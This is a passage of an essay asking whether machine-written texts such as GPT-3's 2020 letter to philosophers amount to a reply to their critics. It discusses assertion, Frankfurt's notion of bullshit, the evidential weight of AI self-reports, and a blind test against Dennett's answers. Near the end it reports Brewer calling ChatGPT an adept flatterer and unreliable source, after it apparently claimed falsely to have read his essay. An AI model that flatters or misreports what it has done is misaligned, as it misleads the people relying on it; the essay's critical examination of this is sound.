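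## Whether a machine had answered its critics

Some readers took the machine texts as GPT-3's own contribution to the debate. Stephen Downes, who runs a website on knowledge and learning, thought the philosophers had made some good points, but that "the highlights of the article are the responses from GPT-3 itself". He then quoted two passages as things that "it" says, one from a story dougmwne had got from GPT-3 and the other from a letter Millière had got from it separately.

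Downes also ended his quotation from the letter at "It is an easy mistake to make", replacing the original's comma with a full stop. The quotation includes the accusation against philosophers but omits the letter's argument that intelligent behaviour can arise in other ways.

Under the essays by Zimmermann and colleagues, the commenter who had linked to the full text of dougmwne's story said it got "rather interesting, in a surprising way". The next comment calls it "the only appropriate and civilized response to this roundtable". In the copy that sidedwards saved, the story opens with a complaint that philosophers have spent decades trying to make computers think like humans. It then says that a computer would probably misinterpret whatever you told it, so you might as well talk to a brick wall.

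The praise may well have been a joke. If someone deliberately posts a rambling machine-written story in reply to a discussion of machines that produce rambling text, the story can be a fitting response, but the person is the one responding, much as someone might answer a speech by playing a recording.

Another commenter, clearly serious, had worked in language-technology start-ups around MIT in the 1980s and later went to graduate school in philosophy, expecting that AI would not arrive in their lifetime. They now thought, "with more than a little terror", that it had, and wrote, "A godlike other has just appeared in embryonic form". The commenter was reacting to GPT-3 in general, not to any of the four replies.

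Calling the letter a response could mean that it is relevant to the essays, that someone is asserting its claims, or that we can learn something about GPT-3 from it. Any of these could be true without the others.

### Is it relevant to the essays?

A text can be relevant without having a speaker. If the wind blew leaves into the shape of a good objection to Khoo's essay, Khoo would still have to deal with the objection. Millière worried about people forgetting this. In Nautilus, he predicts that they may stop engaging with each other's arguments and resort to a "reductio ad machinam", accusing the other person of being a computer. The accusation would be true of the letter, but it wouldn't show that the letter's argument was bad.

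The printed part of the letter argues against an assumption that none of the nine contributors states. It is on the right general topic but misses Vallor's question in particular. In her Noema essay, she complains that researchers spend heavily on finding the mechanisms behind thought while neglecting what thought is good for. The reply that intelligent behaviour can arise through other mechanisms addresses the question she thinks already gets too much attention.

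Another text in the comments is more clearly about one of the essays. Someone pasted in a paragraph by Zimmermann, followed by a version "Simplyfied by simply.so", which appears to be a tool for simplifying text. Zimmermann's paragraph is about the moral, social and political problems that biased language models raise, including relational, communicative, representational and ontological injustice. The simplified version keeps the general idea that AI has moral and social implications, but drops the list of injustices and adds a remark about the real people behind every line of code.

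This is a rough paraphrase, but the tool's input evidently included Zimmermann's words, and readers can compare the two versions. Even so, it would be odd to say that the tool had answered her.

### Does anyone assert it?

Someone who asserts a claim puts it forward as true and takes some responsibility for it. Other people can ask them to defend it and blame them if they had no good reason to say it. Khoo has a similar requirement for real speech, which is an intention to share a thought. Millière doesn't think GPT-3 meets this requirement either. He writes that its utterances have no "purpose", and that it does not "think" before speaking, in the sense of having an idea and finding words to fit it.

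Millière goes further by applying Frankfurt's notion of bullshit. Frankfurt distinguishes the liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, from the bullshitter, who readily mixes true statements with false ones. Millière calls GPT-3 "an artificial bullshit engine" because it is indifferent to truth.

Millière defines bullshit as speech intended to persuade without regard for truth, but he concedes that GPT-3 "has no intention to deceive or convince". GPT-3 therefore meets only half of the definition. Disregard for truth is not enough by itself, since a random number generator also produces output without regard for truth and nobody accuses it of bullshitting.

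Millière could reply that his concern is practical. Without an independent check of the facts, a GPT-3 text that sounds right is not guaranteed to be true, whether or not GPT-3 wants to convince anybody. That is a good reason for caution, but it comes entirely from GPT-3's indifference to truth, and the comparison with a human bullshitter makes it more vivid but adds little else.

The missing intention could also come from the user. A student who hands in a GPT-3 essay to impress the teacher, without caring whether it is true, fits Frankfurt's description of a bullshitter very well, with GPT-3 as the tool. Millière presented the letter as GPT-3's work, so he wasn't doing this and didn't commit himself to its claims. Chalmers, by contrast, did take on some commitment when he said he could endorse the answers he posted.

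So it seems that nobody asserts what the letter says. This makes little difference to its argument, because readers can assess the reasons for themselves, and a bullshitter's argument can still be sound. But it matters a great deal for a statement like "I am not conscious", which gives no reasons, so readers have only the speaker's word for it.

### Is it evidence about GPT-3?

The three printed sentences of Millière's letter contain no self-report and don't mention GPT-3, so any claim about GPT-3's inner life would have to come from the rest of the letter or from the other replies.

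Outsiders can check some of GPT-3's self-reports. In another text that minimaxir posted, the speaker says it is GPT-3, has been reading a lot of philosophy papers, and can pass the Turing test. It then interviews an imaginary David Chalmers about "GPT-3 and general intelligence". The real Chalmers gave his essay almost exactly that title. He wrote that GPT-3 seems closer to passing the test than any earlier system, "although 'closer' does not mean 'close'". If the title was in the prompt, GPT-3 wrote on the essay's topic but contradicted what the essay says about the test.

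Nobody can check a claim about feelings in the same way. Such a claim is evidence of a feeling only if GPT-3 is more likely to make it when the feeling is there than when it isn't. GPT-3 learned from text by people who have feelings and often write about them, so with a suitable prompt it would probably produce "I'm scared" in either case. If the probability is 50 per cent in both cases, a reader who thought there was a 1 per cent chance that GPT-3 had feelings before seeing the sentence should still put it at 1 per cent afterwards. The same reasoning applies if GPT-3 denies having feelings.

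A proper test of self-reports would need some independent access to the model. Researchers could change something inside it without mentioning the change in the prompt, and see whether its report changed accordingly. This was difficult in 2020 because researchers could interpret so little of what went on inside such models.

Askell suggests looking at how people judge whether animals are sentient, which they do by considering the structure and evolution of the animal's nervous system as well as its behaviour. She asks what the equivalent would be for a machine learning model. She allows that the question may be premature, but thinks asking it too late could do much more harm than asking it too early.

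Chalmers also looks to structure, and the reader who had questioned him about it, Hasen, asked which kinds count. Hasen borrowed a dilemma from the philosopher Ned Block. If we require a conscious system to have both the right functional organisation and a physiology like ours, we might wrongly exclude conscious Martians, but if we accept an abstract pattern of computation as enough, we might attribute consciousness to far too many things. A more eloquent letter from GPT-3 wouldn't help us choose between these standards.

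### What a blind test found

The letter wasn't a Turing test either. In the version Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is the person. Millière told readers that GPT-3 had written the letter, and they had no human-written letter to compare it with and no chance to ask questions. Montemayor (2021), in *Language and Intelligence*, later assessed GPT-3 in light of Turing's conversational standards, which require more than a single letter.

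Liam Porr, the student who generated the Guardian's articles, had come closer to a blind test when he published a self-help blog post written by GPT-3. The post reached the top of Hacker News, and Millière reports that hardly anyone suspected the hoax. But nobody had asked those readers to check whether a machine had written it. Rini had predicted that people wouldn't bother to check in everyday online exchanges, as long as they got what they wanted.

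The experiment with Daniel Dennett's work is much more informative. For each question, participants saw Dennett's own answer mixed in with four unselected answers from the specially trained GPT-3, and had to pick out his. Someone guessing at random would be right 20 per cent of the time.

The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51 per cent of the time, while the researchers had expected 80 per cent. Another 302 participants were readers of philosophy blogs, presumably similar to the audience of Daily Nous, and they did about as well as the experts. The remaining 98, who had no special connection with philosophy, were near chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine answers more often than Dennett's.

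The experts chose Dennett's answer 51 per cent of the time. Their other choices were spread over four machine answers, which averaged about 12 per cent each, so Dennett's answer was about four times as popular as a typical machine answer. The result therefore doesn't mean that the machine was as good as Dennett half the time. If the experts had chosen between Dennett's answer and just one machine answer, with the same relative preferences, they would have been right about 81 per cent of the time (51 divided by 63). This is a rough estimate, since some of the machine answers were much more convincing than others.

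The participants in effect selected among the outputs themselves, because anyone who answered wrongly had picked the one of four that seemed to them most like Dennett. Readers at least know how many outputs there were in this case.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to the letter, which didn't come from this specially trained model. The study used only 25 experts, the answers were fairly short, and the experts couldn't ask for an explanation of any answer. More importantly, an answer can be more or less like what Dennett would say because he has views, but the letter can be compared with GPT-3's views about its critics only if it has any, which is in dispute.

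### Letters that got an answer

Five years after the symposium, the philosopher Talbot Brewer did write back to a machine. He published his correspondence with OpenAI's ChatGPT, which was running the later model GPT-4-turbo, in *When the Parrot Talks Back, Part One* (Brewer, 2025). Brewer had likened such systems to parrots in an essay called "The Word Made Lifeless". A reader, Robert Boyles, asked ChatGPT whether it had read the essay. When it answered yes, he asked it to write to Brewer, and he carried the letters in both directions. Boyles told Brewer that he had "suggested none of the content".

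ChatGPT called the essay "The World Made Lifeless". That is a good reason not to take its "yes" at face value, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT hadn't seen the text. Still, the letter was relevant in a way that Millière's excerpt wasn't. ChatGPT wrote that Brewer's real concern was what humans would become in its shadow, and Brewer confirmed this.

Boyles probably influenced the letter more than he thought. He had told Brewer that ChatGPT was on the verge of consciousness, and the letter draws on his earlier conversations with ChatGPT about Parmenides and the Book of Revelation. Brewer suspects that those long conversations had led ChatGPT to treat AI with wonder. They didn't determine everything in the letter, because ChatGPT also wrote "I am not conscious".

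Brewer begins his answer by worrying about writing a letter to GPT-3 at all. A letter is addressed to somebody, so he would contradict himself by sending one to a thing that merely strings words together. He decides to use "you" tentatively.

Brewer then turns to ChatGPT's claim that the two of them were "aligned" on his concern. ChatGPT had said it might become a substitute for reflection or a Socratic gadfly that provokes people to think, as if it were waiting to find out which. Brewer points out that Socrates was *determined* to be a gadfly, whether the Athenians wanted one or not. He asks whether ChatGPT cares what it becomes. If it does, he argues, it must have hopes and fears, which it had denied having. If it doesn't, he asks why it cares whether he calls it a parrot.

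This is a strong objection to reading the letter as sincere, but not to the view that the model used the language of caring because such letters usually do. Montemayor had made a related point in 2020, when he wrote that language serves needs that only agents embedded in an environment have and care about satisfying.

As Brewer's conversation with ChatGPT went on, it declared that it intended to "serve reflection" and "amplify wonder", then soon conceded that it couldn't carry out any intention beyond a single thread of messages. Vallor would have expected this, since her test of understanding was whether a position holds up under questions from other people. Brewer found the letters witty and sometimes eloquent, but called ChatGPT an adept flatterer and a highly unreliable source of information.

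Human go-betweens tend to play down their own part. In *When Claudia met Claudius*, the biologist Dawkins (2026) describes passing letters between two separate conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He called himself a "passive postman playing no part in the conversation". But he had named both correspondents, talked to one of them for about three days, proposed the exchange, asked for short letters and invited Claudia to go first. Claudia wrote of the pair in its letter, "We are both shaped by him".

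Dawkins had an "overwhelming feeling" that the AIs were human and found it extremely hard not to treat them as friends. Shevlin had felt something similar with GPT-3 while being sure it had no mind, so the feeling is weak evidence that a machine has one.

Weinberg (2026), the editor of Daily Nous, reports in *A Request from an AI* that in October 2026 he got an e-mail from an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to act on its own. The agent called itself Clips and said it ran on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It had written an essay for a competition in AI philosophy but couldn't enter because the rules require a "human custodian" who supplies a real name and e-mail address.

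By its own account, Clips had a memory that persisted between its actions, which GPT-3 lacked. Buckner had suggested something like this in 2020 to give a language model more of a perspective of its own. Clips could also answer follow-up questions. When Weinberg asked why it objected to the custodian rule, it replied that it didn't exactly object, and that its real complaint was about the gap between an essay's author and the entrant. Weinberg found the end of this explanation muddy. He also wondered whether somebody was playing a trick on him, and the e-mails alone couldn't rule that out, whereas readers of Millière's letter at least knew which human was involved.

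The custodian rule doesn't provide anyone to vouch for the essay's claims, since the custodian can handle the submission and correspondence without counting as the essay's philosophical author. That may be fine for a competition, but Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes that AI-written articles have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and philosophers have received AI-written referee reports. Such a report may well contain a good objection, but if the philosopher who receives it can't make sense of the objection, she needs a person willing to explain or withdraw it.
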